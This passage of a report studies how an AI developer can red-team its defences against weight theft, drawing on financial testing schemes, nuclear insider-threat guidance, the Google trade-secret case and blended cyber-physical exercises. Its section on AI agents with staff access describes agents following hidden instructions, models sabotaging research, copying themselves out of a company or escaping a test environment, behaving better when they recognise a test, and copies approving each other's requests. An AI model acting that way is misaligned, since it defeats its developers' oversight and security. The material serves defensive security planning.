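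DORA's timetable is poorly suited to an AI facility that changes quickly. Suppose an authority notified Corran on 1 January and Corran used all the time that DORA allows. The attack would begin around the end of July, and the remediation plan would be due at the end of the following February at the earliest. By then Corran might have a new model, a redesigned network and a second leased hall, none of which the red team had seen. Also, if testing lasts twelve weeks every three years, no testing takes place for 92 per cent of the time.

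Banks partly fill this gap with simpler tests, which DORA requires at least once a year for every system behind an important function. A developer could do the same, and repeat its larger tests after events such as moving weights to a new site or training a much more dangerous model, instead of on a fixed schedule. To start these tests quickly, it would need to keep testers under contract and get its suppliers' consent in advance. Preparation and paperwork take up most of the 60 weeks, so a developer could save a lot of time without shortening the attack.

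The supervisor is the hardest part of the financial schemes to replace when testing AI developers. In finance, a public authority picks the firms, approves the scope and scenarios, follows the attack week by week, reads the results and receives the remediation plan. No authority does this for AI developers. A company could ask an outside body to approve its scope and receive the full report, which would make it harder to rig a test or hide the result. But that body could not force the company to hold the test or carry out expensive repairs. A promise of regular tests in a developer's SB 53 framework would have some legal force, but it would not provide officials able to judge how demanding the tests were.

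A supervisor can judge whether a test was fair and whether repairs are on schedule without learning how an attacker could reach the weights, so fear of disclosure is a weaker objection to having a supervisor than it may seem. The Bank of England tells firms to remove system names and technical details from reports before sharing them with regulators, and European authorities can likewise ask for versions without sensitive information.

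Governments could base such a scheme on TIBER-EU, which the European Central Bank wrote so that countries can extend it to other sectors, such as telecommunications and utilities. A European government could therefore invite AI developers to take part and make physical entry a compulsory addition. It would first have to find staff who know both how to run such a test and how an AI company works, and few officials yet do. The European Commission reports that experience supports assigning at least two test managers to each test, with enough skill to challenge the testers' proposals.

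## Testing defences against insiders

A red team can start a test with an ordinary employee's account and building pass. This shows what a disloyal employee could do and how soon colleagues would notice, but not whether any real employee would betray the company. A developer must therefore also decide whom to trust with access, and keep reviewing that decision.

### Kinds of insider

The IAEA's *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats*, published in 2020, sorts insiders by what they know and how far they will go. An unwitting insider means no harm and does not realise that an adversary is using them, for example by getting them to open a malicious link. An insider adversary acts knowingly and may be:

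- passive, supplying information but doing nothing else;
- active and non-violent, using stealth or deceit, perhaps by ignoring an alarm or opening a door;
- active and violent, and so also willing to use force against staff.

The IAEA expects a passive insider to stop if exposure seems likely. An active, non-violent insider might risk the theft being noticed, but probably not being identified as the thief. An alarm that reveals a transfer but not who made it, as happens when several people share an account, may therefore deter nobody. A test should record both when the first alarm sounds and when the defenders identify the right person.

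Insiders have up to three advantages over outsiders: access, authority and knowledge. One may be enough. In the IAEA's example, a headquarters manager with almost no access to the plant could use their authority to issue a counterfeit delivery order. A senior researcher at an AI company might similarly persuade an engineer to copy a file that the researcher cannot access. Corran, the fictional developer, plans to lend its testers an ordinary account, which gives them access but little authority or knowledge. If the testers fail, an employee with more authority or knowledge might still succeed.

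Careless people do not fit these categories well, because there may be no adversary involved. According to SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026), the acting director of CISA uploaded sensitive contracting documents to a public version of ChatGPT under a temporary exception to the rules. A researcher who leaves a copy of the weights on an unmonitored server creates the same kind of risk.

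### The theft at Google

Court records describe in unusual detail how one employee stole AI secrets. Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on software for its AI data centres. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he copied more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. The files described Google's AI chips, the machines that house them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. Ding did not tell Google that a Chinese start-up had offered him the post of chief technology officer in June 2022, or that he had founded a Chinese company of his own by the end of May 2023.

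Google had many of the controls that a security auditor would look for. It protected its buildings with guards, cameras and badge readers. It logged file transfers, limited network access for employees travelling in China, and compared badge records with logins to spot anyone who seemed to be in two places at once. Only staff who needed the files Ding copied for their work could open them. Ding was one of those staff, so the access limits could not stop him from reading the files, and the way he copied them helped him avoid immediate detection.

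Google noticed him only in December 2023, when he uploaded more files while in China. On 8 December, he told an investigator that he had uploaded the files to keep a record of his work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He did not mention the earlier files. About three weeks later, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a Chinese company. It then suspended his access and searched his past activity, 19 months after the first upload.

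The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, which summarises the trial evidence, reports that the engineer downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. He resigned on 26 December, so he must have downloaded them after signing the statement. If Google had searched his network activity on 8 December, it could have found the earlier uploads before he made that download.

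Google also found camera footage of another employee scanning Ding's badge on three days when Ding was in China. The colleague said Ding had asked for this so that he would appear to be at work. The colleague knowingly created a false record but may have known nothing about the theft, and so falls between an unwitting insider and an active one. It is unclear from the indictment whether the comparison of badge scans with logins raised an alarm on those days.

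In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. His lawyer had told the jury that he never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents (Bloomberg Government, *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*, 2026). In August, the judge upheld the theft counts but threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). In September, the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). In October, the US government imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess,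 *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026). He is appealing against his conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

The judge found the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. That is worrying for AI developers, because a disorganised thief kept going for almost a year at one of the world's largest technology companies. A more skilled thief might never have appeared in court, so cases like this probably make insiders look clumsier than they are. However, Ding took documents, and terabytes of weights would be much harder to move unnoticed, so his case is better evidence about the security of research secrets than about the security of weights.

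### What a tester with staff access can check

Ding's access to the files was legitimate, but a tester could have examined most of what went wrong afterwards. The table lists the defences that a tester with ordinary staff access can check using stand-in files.

| Defence | Question for the test | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Access limits | Does the account or pass open anything that its holder's job does not require? | Systems and rooms wrongly open |
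| Two-person rules | Does the second person examine a request before approving it? | Share of improper requests refused |
| Logging | Do the records show who took which file? | Time needed to reconstruct the tester's actions |
| Alarms | Does anyone look into an unusual transfer? | Time from the transfer to the first human response |
| Colleagues' reporting | Do staff report a request to break a rule? | Share who report it, and how soon |
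| Follow-up | Does one warning lead to a search of earlier activity? | Share of the tester's earlier actions found |

The last row is easy to forget because most tests end when the defenders catch the tester. Google caught Ding in early December but accepted his explanation. Corran could have its tester offer a plausible excuse when challenged, and see whether the investigators check it against the logs.

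A two-person rule requires two authorised people to approve an action or be present for it. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues requires two people to be present at all times in areas that hold protected systems. It also requires two people to authorise critical operations on the weights, including at least one from the most carefully vetted group of staff.

How much this helps depends on whether the second person pays attention. In Nevo's illustration, each employee has a 2 per cent chance of being dishonest. If a dishonest employee needs an equally dishonest partner, the chance that a given employee is dishonest and gets a request approved is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04 per cent. Now suppose that honest colleagues approve 30 per cent of requests without looking. The chance becomes

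0.02 × (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.3) ≈ 0.006,

or about 0.6 per cent, which is 16 times as high. A tester can estimate the 30 per cent by making improper requests and counting the approvals. Nobody can estimate the 2 per cent that way.

Even this calculation overstates the defenders' chances, because it assumes that the partner is chosen at random. The IAEA points out that insiders can pick the weakest target and the best moment. A thief would presumably also take the request to the least careful colleague. The US government's catalogue of security controls, on which the SL5 draft builds, suggests rotating approval duty to make collusion harder. Rotation also prevents the thief from choosing the partner. Collusion is hard to test for directly because there are so many possible pairs of employees, and the IAEA suggests instead evaluating the measures that hinder it, such as dividing up access.

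Testers simulating a slow theft should vary the size, timing and type of file, because they may learn little more from repeating one kind of transfer a hundred times than from doing it once. The IAEA notes that a thief who repeats the same act many times is more likely to be noticed. If each of 1,000 files had an independent 1 per cent chance of drawing a response, the chance that none did would be 0.99^1000, or less than one in 20,000. Yet the files Ding took drew no known response for more than a year. He may have moved many at once, but more likely the chances were not independent, and whatever hid one file also hid the others.

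The person who answers the alarm could be the thief. The IAEA wants response procedures to allow for this, since an insider on the response team could create an emergency, or use an emergency exercise, as cover. At Corran, an analyst working alone at night could dismiss an alarm caused by their own transfer. The control team could test for this by asking the analyst on duty to ignore a particular alarm and seeing whether it reaches anyone else.

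A tester with a borrowed account is also still a stranger to the staff. Ding's colleague scanned a badge for someone they knew, and would probably have refused a stranger. A long-serving employee who agreed to play the thief would make the test more realistic, but colleagues who trusted that person might resent it for years.

RAND lists occasional integrity tests of employees at SL4, and the obvious form is a fake bribe. Even if 50 employees were offered one and all refused, the underlying rate of acceptance could still be almost 6 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence (0.942^50 ≈ 0.05). A bigger problem is that the offer is artificial. Employees who refuse money from a stranger in March might behave differently in October, if they are in debt and someone has threatened their family. A failure may reveal a real danger, but a pass shows only what an employee did on one occasion and is no reason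 to relax the controls on anyone's access.

### Tests that deceive staff

Simulated phishing is a simple way to test whether outsiders can turn staff into unwitting insiders. The company sends employees a harmless imitation of a fraudulent message and counts how many click on it. Managers like the resulting percentage because it is easy to track, but it depends heavily on how convincing the message was. A fall from one year to the next may only mean that the later message was less convincing.

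A low click rate is also less reassuring than it looks. If each of 100 employees has a 3 per cent chance of clicking, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.97^100, or about 95 per cent, and the attacker may need only one. Likewise, if each employee has only a 3 per cent chance of reporting the message promptly, the security team will probably still get at least one report. The time until the first report and the security team's response are therefore more useful measures than the number of clicks. Since somebody will eventually click, a developer should also check what an attacker could reach from that employee's account.

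Legal limits on such tests vary from country to country. The IAEA warns that national laws may restrict how far an employer can check a person's background, and Thiergart and colleagues allow for differences between jurisdictions in how a company monitors its staff. The federal catalogue advises involving lawyers before using personnel records to look for insiders, because of privacy concerns. If a developer has offices in several countries, a test that is lawful in one may be unlawful in another. It needs legal advice for each office before the test, as European regulators expect of the banks they oversee.

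Some lawful tests would still be wrong. An attacker trying to recruit an insider might exploit an employee's debts, illness or sick child, but a company that did this as a test would harm the people it relies on. Corran could exclude such pretexts and state in its report that a real attacker would use them. It should also tell employees soon after a test that they were deceived, and give managers results by team, not by name.

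Punishing people who fail can also discourage reporting. The IAEA urges managers to let staff report suspicious behaviour without fear of discipline. An employee who expects a reprimand for clicking on a message has a reason to hide the mistake, and the security team then loses its earliest warning of a real attack. The company should treat serious misconduct found during a test differently, and decide beforehand who will handle it.

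There is a strong case for unannounced tests where staff might otherwise prepare. Guards at Y-12 saw the plans for a test in advance, which made the results worthless. People also follow approval rules more carefully when they expect to be watched. The IAEA includes unannounced inspections among the measures an operator might use.

The main argument against unannounced tests is that they can damage the loyalty a company is trying to protect. The IAEA counts good working conditions and recognition as security measures because they make employees more loyal, and staff who feel their employer is always trying to trap them may become less loyal. Frequent tests can also teach people to dismiss a real attack as another exercise. Much of this objection applies to tests of people's character. Corran can test its approval rules, alarms and helpdesk without warning if it has told staff that such tests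 happen during the year. It has much less to gain from secret tests of individual loyalty, which do more damage and prove little.

### Vetting and continuing checks

Testing cannot establish who is loyal, so nuclear operators try to reduce the risk by checking staff before they get access and for as long as they keep it. Such schemes are often called human reliability programmes. The IAEA recommends verifying applicants' identities and work histories, then looking for anything that might lead them to cause harm or let someone coerce them, such as debt, addiction, a grievance or an extreme ideology. Employers may draw on criminal, financial and medical records where the law allows, and on what colleagues have noticed.

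The checks continue because people's circumstances change. They can include random tests for drugs or alcohol during a shift. A network administrator should be checked more often than someone in human resources. Managers learn to recognise worrying behaviour and pass on their concerns. If a person's assessment changes, the operator can reduce their access until it has reassessed them. The IAEA also suggests offering help with financial, medical or psychological problems, which may remove a motive and encourage people to admit they are in trouble.

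Nobody knows how many thefts such programmes prevent. The IAEA accepts that preventive measures are hard to evaluate quantitatively, but an operator can still test whether staff follow the procedures. For an AI developer, this would mean testing whether background checks happen on time, whether anyone acts on a manager's concern, and whether people lose access when they leave. Ding kept his network access for about three days after he resigned, and lost it only because Google had learned about his company.

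The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues adapts these ideas to AI companies. It would assign every job one of five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 to SenL-5, based on the job's access to the most dangerous models and the systems that protect them. The employee's obligations increase with each level.

| Level | Main obligations and checks |
|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Standard confidentiality agreement; consent to monitoring; periodic criminal checks and account audits |
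| SenL-3 | Reporting of foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Notice of travel; acceptance of two-person authorisation; interviews with the employee and referees |
| SenL-5 | Special rules for custodians of the weights; intensive monitoring; restrictions after leaving the company |

Everyone fills in a background form modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances. The company repeats its screening every 18 months at SenL-1, and more often at higher levels, down to every 13 months at SenL-5. Only SenL-5 staff may enter the protected areas without an escort.

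Ding's case suggests both the value and the limits of this scheme. His thefts went undiscovered for 19 months, so he would have faced at least one new screening at any level. That screening might have found his Chinese company, which he was openly presenting to investors. But the rules on foreign contacts, second jobs and travel depend on employees telling the truth. Google's contract already forbade conflicting work, and the company told employees to report working from abroad, but Ding kept quiet. Such rules work best when the company checks what people report against other records, and a red team can test whether it does.

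Thiergart and colleagues call their private vetting scheme the strongest feasible approximation of government clearances in the private sector, but they list as an open question whether it can withstand the attackers that SL5 is meant to stop. A company can use only records it may lawfully obtain, while a government may know from its own intelligence that a foreign service has approached an applicant. The draft mentions that governments could help through classified contracts, information-sharing arrangements and new legal powers. All three would take time and would give a government some influence over whom an AI company employs.

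The two-person rules in the draft partly make up for this weakness by preventing any one person from taking the weights alone, even when the company cannot be sure whom to trust. The results of a two-person test are therefore especially important at SL5, where the attacker could spend years placing someone on the staff.

### AI agents with staff access

Some insiders are now AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. AI developers use agents to write code and run experiments, and many of them need the kind of access an employee has. CISA revised its guide to insider threats in 2026, for the first time since 2020, and SecureWorld linked the timing partly to the fast-growing number of agents inside organisations. Thiergart and colleagues describe AI models that might sabotage research or copy themselves out of the company as "a distinct form of insider threat".

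The insider categories used in nuclear security also fit AI agents well. An agent that follows malicious instructions hidden in a document resembles an unwitting insider, while one that pursues aims its developer never intended resembles an insider adversary. An agent may also have all three of an insider's advantages: access, authority over other agents, and knowledge of the code that can exceed any single employee's.

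Thiergart and colleagues expect the SL5 draft's defences against foreign states to cover much of this threat. A physical limit on outgoing data works regardless of who or what is sending it. The draft also confines experiments run by AI models to environments separate from the enclaves that hold the weights, and allows code into an enclave only after it has passed testing and been cryptographically signed. But confinement can fail, as it did in July 2026 when OpenAI models left a test environment, so a red team should test the confinement as well as the agent.

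A red team can test an AI agent's access in the same way as an employee's, by taking over its account and checking the limits, logs and alarms. A developer can also put copies of one agent in the same tempting situation thousands of times and count how often they misbehave, which is impossible with people. This comes closer to measuring loyalty than any test of an employee, but an agent that recognises the test may behave better than it otherwise would. The developer also has to repeat the test for each new model.

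Two copies of the same model are likely to make the same mistakes and fall for the same deception, so they should not be treated as independent, as the two people were in the calculation above. If one agent requests a transfer and a copy of it approves, the two-person rule is in effect a one-person rule. At least one approval for any operation on the weights should come from a human, and a test should check that the human reads the request, especially if agents send hundreds of requests a day.

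Developers have published little about how they test any of these defences. Anthropic lists two-person approval for access to its weights, but does not report how well the rule has held up in tests. The METR employee's test of its agent monitoring was a sensible start. A fuller test would also measure how quickly staff can cut off an agent's access, since an agent can open many files in the time an analyst takes to read an alarm.

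## Joining the three tests in one exercise

A thief who combined physical, cyber and insider methods might succeed against Corran even if three companies had separately tested its guards, network and insider defences and all given it good reports. Separate tests are poorly suited to finding two kinds of problem. A warning can get lost between guards, network defenders and personnel officers, and controls that look separate can fail together because they depend on the same cable, password or person.

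Nuclear specialists call a combined cyber and physical attack a blended attack. *Comparison of Two Methods to Quantify Cyber and Physical Security Effectiveness* (Gordon and Wyss, 2005) pointed out that evaluators assessed cyber and physical security separately, so they did not model an attacker who disables a sensor by computer before breaking in. Twenty years later, the main international guide on testing physical protection, the IAEA's *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems at Nuclear Facilities*, covers some aspects of blended attacks but leaves the assessment of computer security to other publications.

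### Warnings that get lost between teams

The most detailed public evidence comes from an exercise in May 2023 at Sandia National Laboratories, an American government laboratory that studies nuclear security. Erdman, Rowland and colleagues believed it was the first force-on-force exercise to include a full cyberattack (*Canada-US Blended Cyber-Physical Security Exercise*, 2023). Guards and network defenders from Bruce Power, a Canadian nuclear company, protected a mock site without knowing the scenario. The attackers, who had an insider's help, interfered with access controls and cameras, then tried to break in.

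The guards recognised a possible attack about 75 minutes before the network analysts did. Both groups knew that a device controlling entry was not working normally. The analysts kept returning to their alert's wording, "unusual account login", which probably sounded routine to them. The guards described the same problem as "potential unauthorized access to the protected area" and began to prepare. The analysts declared an incident more than 80 minutes after their first alert. In the afternoon, the guards locked down the entrance, accounted for everyone on site, asked for extra patrols and stopped the intruders just short of the inner area.

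Erdman and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to security culture, because the company continually trains its guards to believe that the threat is real. The guards also worked around the clock and had a spare shift, while the analysts worked office hours on weekdays and had no reserve. The analysts also hesitated to declare an incident because declaring an earlier one had caused trouble for their colleagues and managers.

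Separate tests would probably have rated the guards good and the analysts slow, without showing that the guards could make up for the analysts' delay. Guards at an AI company often could not do this, because they cannot see a file leaving over the network. The analysts would have to act first, and an 80-minute delay could be long enough for an attacker to take the file.

Other exercises have exposed problems with communication. In October 2017, staff from three Swedish nuclear plants took a couple of hours to disconnect a hijacked industrial computer in a simulated power station and arrange its repair. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Hacking Nuclear Systems Is the Ultimate Cyber Threat. Are We Prepared?* (2018), the main early lesson was that participants had to trust each other, since the computer specialists normally handled incidents alone. GridEx VI, which simulated cyber and physical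 attacks on the North American power grid, involved many more organisations. According to HSToday's *GridExVI Finds Communications Challenges That Could Cripple Response to Attacks*, participants found communications "severely strained", enough that the restoration of power could almost halt. Corran could have the same difficulty on a smaller scale, because its landlord, cloud supplier and guards belong to different organisations.

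Slovenia's KiVA2022 exercise covered all three kinds of attack at a fictional nuclear site. It opened with surveillance video of a disgruntled employee, then added outside cyberattacks and physical intrusions. The IAEA reports that 70 experts attended and that the scenario used real industrial control equipment. The next exercise in the series, held in December 2025, was a tabletop discussion. GOV.SI's *KiVA2025* (2025) says the organisers grouped plant operators with specialists in office computers and industrial control systems, a combination it calls rare. Neither account covers how quickly participants responded or what went wrong, so they are better evidence of how to organise such an exercise than of how well sites perform.

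None of these accounts mentions personnel officers among the players, although these officers may be the first to hear about an employee's debts, grievance or second job. Google, for example, searched Linwei Ding's earlier activity only after it learned of his Chinese company. A combined test could give a personnel officer an invented report that an employee has an undeclared second job, then record whether and how soon the analysts who monitor that employee's account hear about it.

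### The effectiveness formula

Nuclear evaluators express the strength of a site's physical protection as a single probability. Snell (2013), in *Report on Project Action Sheet PP05 Task 3*, gives the standard formula:

P_E = P_I × P_N.

The system's effectiveness, P_E, is the chance that it defeats an attack. It is the probability of interruption, P_I, multiplied by the probability of neutralisation, P_N. P_I is the chance that guards confront the attackers before they finish, and P_N is the chance that the guards then stop them. If guards confront nine attacks in ten and win eight of every ten confrontations, effectiveness is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 per cent.

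An alarm counts towards P_I only if it sounds early enough. In the earlier example of robbers who need eight minutes and police who need fifteen, an alarm on the server room door would come too late, however reliable it was. Evaluators find the last point on each route where detection still leaves time to respond, and ignore any alarm after it. They then rate the whole site's protection by its weakest route. A route that starts in the network and ends in the building might not appear in either a physical or a network assessment, even if it is the weakest.

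For weight theft, interruption would mean that someone with the authority to act learns of the theft before a copy leaves. Neutralisation would mean that this person then cuts the connection or stops the courier.

Evaluators assume the two probabilities are independent when they measure P_I and P_N in separate tests and multiply the results as if conditions had been the same in both. The formula does not require this assumption, because P_N is defined as the guards' chance of winning once they have confronted the attackers. Suppose a single network intrusion blinds the cameras and disrupts the guards' radios, reducing P_I to 0.5 and P_N to 0.4. Effectiveness falls to 20 per cent, although both original measurements were accurate.

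Evaluators make a similar assumption when they combine layers of defence. Suppose a site has three layers and each misses 10 per cent of attempts. If the layers are independent, the chance that all three miss the same attempt is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent. Now suppose that in 5 per cent of attempts an insider removes two of the layers, leaving one that still misses 10 per cent. The overall chance of a miss becomes

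0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.00595,

or about 0.6 per cent, six times as much.

Attempts with an insider's help make up only 5 per cent of the total but account for 84 per cent of the misses, which affects where the site should spend its money. Halving each layer's miss rate to 5 per cent would reduce the overall miss rate to about 0.26 per cent. Leaving the layers alone but making it harder for one person to remove two of them, so that this happened in 1 per cent of attempts instead of 5, would reduce it further, to about 0.2 per cent. Testing each layer separately would not reveal this choice, because each layer would still miss 10 per cent of attempts however often the testers tried it.

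Gordon and Wyss adapted the formula to an attacker who can choose whether to begin with a cyberattack. Let P_EC be the chance that the network defences hold, and P_EP the chance that physical protection works after a successful cyberattack has weakened it. Then

P_E = 1 − (1 − P_EP) × (1 − P_EC).

Suppose physical protection normally stops 90 per cent of attacks but only 40 per cent after a successful cyberattack. If the network defences hold half the time, the site stops 70 per cent of combined attacks (1 − 0.6 × 0.5), so a sensible attacker would start with the network. If they hold 90 per cent of the time, the site stops 94 per cent of combined attacks, and the attacker would do better to attack the building directly. Gordon and Wyss concluded that a site gains little from strengthening one kind of security while neglecting the other.

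The formula can overstate effectiveness because it counts the whole attack as defeated once the cyberattack fails. If the failed cyberattack went unnoticed and the attacker then tried to get into the building, effectiveness in the 70 per cent case would be 65 per cent. Separate tests also can't measure P_EP, because it describes physical protection in a weakened state that an ordinary test of guards and doors would not create.

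### Controls that fail together

Sandia has since measured weakened states of this kind, but only on paper and by computer. *Cyber-Physical Attack* (Hahn, 2026) describes tabletop exercises on three designs for small nuclear reactors. Because nobody can reliably estimate the chance that a cyberattack will succeed, the team assumed success and studied the consequences. It disabled three electronic security functions, separately and in every combination, then worked through an assault by five attackers with an insider's help.

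At one site the attackers lost every time, partly because the sabotage would have taken them more than an hour. At another they could win without a cyberattack, although one improved their chances. The effect of joint failure was clearest at the third site, where the attackers lost whenever only one function was disabled, though they twice reached their target before losing. They won when two functions were disabled in two of the three possible pairings, and when all three functions were disabled.

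Hahn also reports computer simulations of an attack on an invented reactor site with four electronic security systems. The team ran all sixteen combinations of working and disabled systems. The defenders won more than 96 per cent of the time in twelve combinations, about 65 per cent in two, and about 16 per cent in the other two. This pattern would be expected if two of the systems could compensate for each other, so that the defence suffered badly only when both were disabled. The average across all sixteen combinations, 84 per cent, would hide this.

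Other sites may depend heavily on one component. *Effectiveness evaluation of a nuclear facility security system* (2023) modelled an attack on a single digital part of a site's physical protection and found that it significantly reduced effectiveness. All these results come from models of imaginary sites, so the percentages do not apply to any real building. They still give a developer a reason to find out which of its controls share a network, a power supply or an administrator.

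*Cyber-Physical Tabletop Exercise for Small Modular Reactor Facilities* (Evans, Sweet and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier exercise by Sandia and Idaho National Laboratory that worked through four attacks on an imaginary site. The cyberattacks considerably delayed detection, helped by shared administrator passwords and a security network with no internal divisions. The defenders still won all four times because the last layers of protection, such as guard positions and physical barriers, did not depend on the network. In the hardest case, which included an insider and went beyond the threat the site was designed for, the defenders lost six people.

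The SL5 draft's physical limit on outgoing data follows the same principle. A combined test should check whether such a layer is independent, including whether one person could switch it off.

### Three ways to combine the tests

In a tabletop exercise, the players describe what they would do in an attack. Evans and colleagues used three teams (attackers, defenders and referees), each with one cyber expert and one physical security expert. The attackers and defenders had about an hour to plan each scenario in separate rooms, and only the side taking its turn could be in the room with the referees. The teams then met to discuss what they would change.

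In linked tests, the next team starts by assuming what the previous team showed was possible. Hahn's exercises worked this way on paper, and a developer could do the same with live teams. If Corran's network testers showed that they could disable an alarm, they would leave it on, and the control team would later tell the physical team to assume it was off. The site's real defenses stay in place, and each team can work at its own pace.

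However, linked tests can carry forward the attackers' gains from the first stage but leave out what the defenders have learned. Evans and colleagues ran one of their scenarios a second time after giving the site a centre that monitored its networks. The analysts noticed the intrusion and warned the guards, who then stopped the attackers earlier and lost nobody. If Corran's analysts spot the network team in March, the guards in April's physical test should have whatever warning the analysts would have passed on.

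In a continuous live exercise, the attack runs from beginning to end against people doing their normal jobs. Only this format can measure how long a warning takes to travel from one group to another. Erdman and colleagues note that a tabletop exercise cannot properly test speed and reliability because it leaves out the technology.

| | Tabletop exercise | Linked tests | Continuous live exercise |
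|---|---|---|---|
| Public example | Evans and colleagues; KiVA2025 | Hahn, on paper | Erdman and colleagues |
| Cost | Low: about seven people for Evans and colleagues' exercise | Moderate: the separate tests plus coordination | High: 49 Sandia staff, more than 45 foreign participants and observers, and almost 19 months |
| Realism | Low: players say what they would do | Moderate: each stage can be real, but the joins are assumed | High, if the attackers can adapt and the timing is natural |
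| Safety | Very safe, though notes may reveal weaknesses | Safer than a live exercise, since nobody has to disable real protection for the next stage | Needs controllers and strict limits |
| Best at showing | Unclear responsibilities and gaps in plans | What an attacker could do with an earlier success | Delays, missed warnings and mistakes under pressure |
| Weak at showing | Whether people and equipment would perform | Whether one group would warn another in time | How often the same result would occur |

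The Canada-US exercise was live, but several design choices made it less realistic. Its designers fitted the events into one working day, whereas real attacks on sensitive networks usually take much longer. The attackers followed a fixed script whatever the defenders did. An actor who already knew the right answers played the engineer who carried information between the analysts and guards, which made one of the most important handovers easier. The organisers also ruled out any attack on the analysts' monitoring centre, so the analysts never had to consider whether their own screens were reliable.

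A developer would have to decide which of these compromises to accept. It could let the attackers adapt and spread the exercise over several weeks, as banks do, but keeping guards and controllers on standby that long would be expensive. Corran could instead run the network stage unscripted for weeks and bring in the physical team for a day or two near the end.

### The case against combined tests

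Combined exercises are expensive, so few organisations repeat them. Erdman and colleagues describe their results as anecdotal because they ran only one scenario. Snell similarly argues that guards who lose their only force-on-force exercise would not necessarily lose every time. A developer could spend the same money on dozens of smaller tests and learn much more about each alarm and door.

Results from a combined exercise are also hard to explain. The 75-minute gap in the Canada-US exercise could have come from better training, as Erdman and colleagues believe, but the groups also had different information. The analysts focused on a vaguely worded alert, and the guards on a manufacturer's report that the device might have lost its access settings. If the analysts had given that report the same attention, they might have reacted just as fast. One exercise is not enough to tell which explanation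 is right, and more training would do little good if the problem was the wording of the alert.

These objections are a good reason to test the components first. *The Treatment of Blended Attacks in Nuclear Security Effectiveness Assessments* (Snell and Rivers, 2015) proposes a sequence for nuclear sites. Evaluators first use ordinary methods to assess the site against outsiders, insiders and the two working together, and identify the controls on which its protection most depends. They then check which of those controls a cyberattack could defeat, and combine the results. The combined stage stays small because it can leave out controls that matter little or that no cyberattack can reach. Snell also recommends a detailed tabletop exercise before any simulation or live exercise, to check that the scenario makes sense and that guards would respond as planned.

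Component tests can find a broken alarm with little effort. A developer that leaves the fault for the combined exercise to find wastes the time of everyone whose part was due to start after the alarm sounded. Preparing for an exercise can also be useful in itself. While building the equipment for the Canada-US exercise, the team discovered a previously undisclosed flaw in an access-control device.

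With this approach, the combined stage may never take place, because there is always another component to test and each contractor can report success. Component tests also cannot cover a handover between two groups, no matter how many tests a developer runs. Corran should therefore set a date and budget for the combined stage before the component tests begin.

Corran could start with a one-day tabletop exercise for its network analysts, a personnel officer, the landlord's guards and someone with the authority to disconnect the servers. During the twelve-week test, the network and physical teams could run linked tests. The live exercise at the end could last a few hours and concentrate on the handover that caused the most confusion in the tabletop. If a warning failed to get through, Corran could repeat that part alone, first with a clearer alert and then with a different person on call, to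 see which change fixed the problem.

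## Who should be on the red team, and who should employ it

Corran's combined exercise needs a team that can test a building, a network and staff habits, and very few people can test all three. The table lists the roles to fill and the published schemes that require or recommend each. One person may fill several roles.

| Role | What the person does | Schemes that require or recommend it |
|---|---|---|
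| Lead | Directs the team and reports to the control team | DORA |
| Physical security | Tests entrances, barriers and guards | NRC; RAND from SL3; DORA requires the knowledge but not the test |
| Networks | Tests computer systems and accounts | CBEST, TIBER-EU and DORA; RAND from SL3 |
| AI infrastructure | Knows how a developer stores, moves and runs weights | None |
| Insider risk | Plays a disloyal employee, or advises whoever does | RAND from SL3; CBEST requires at least a discussion of such an attack |
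| Safety | Stops the exercise before anyone gets hurt | NRC |
| Law | Checks permissions and the limits on deception | TIBER-EU, for certain activities |
| Intelligence | Studies the likely attackers | CBEST, TIBER-EU and DORA |

None of these schemes requires testers who understand AI infrastructure. A tester who has spent ten years attacking banks may not recognise a usable copy of the weights, or may halt an expensive training run by accident. Most people with this knowledge work for AI developers, so Corran would probably have to lend the team one of its own engineers. That engineer should not help run the defences under test. The loan also counts as access granted to the team, because a real attacker would have to recruit such a person.

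The person responsible for safety should not be one of the attackers, because an attacker who is about to win may be tempted to ignore a hazard. In the NRC's mock assaults, separate controllers keep people safe and make sure both sides follow the rules, according to *NRC's Oversight of the Force-on-Force Program* (NRC Office of the Inspector General, 2006).

### DORA's rules on testers

DORA and its technical standards set detailed public rules on who may carry out a test. An outside red team needs a manager with at least five years' experience in penetration testing and red-teaming, and at least two more testers with two years each. The team's employer must supply at least five references from earlier assignments. It must also hold a recognised accreditation or follow a formal code of conduct, and carry insurance against misconduct and negligence.

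A financial firm may use its own employees as testers if its authority approves and is satisfied that the firm has enough resources and has avoided conflicts of interest. The employees must have worked for the firm or its group for at least a year, and the threat intelligence must still come from an outside provider. Every third test must use outside testers, so a firm that tests every three years, as is normal, could go nine years between tests by outsiders. The euro area's most significant banks may use only outside testers.

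An AI developer could copy most of this. It would struggle to find a company with five references from AI facilities, and would have to accept experience at banks, power plants or government sites instead. Insurance would be less useful to it than to a bank, because a payout cannot recover stolen weights. Meeting the rules on experience is also little evidence that a tester would resist a bribe. Anyone who might reach the weights needs vetting at least as strict as the SL5 draft requires for staff with the same access.

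### In-house, commercial, shared and government teams

A developer can use its own staff, hire a commercial firm, share a team with other developers or ask a government to do the work.

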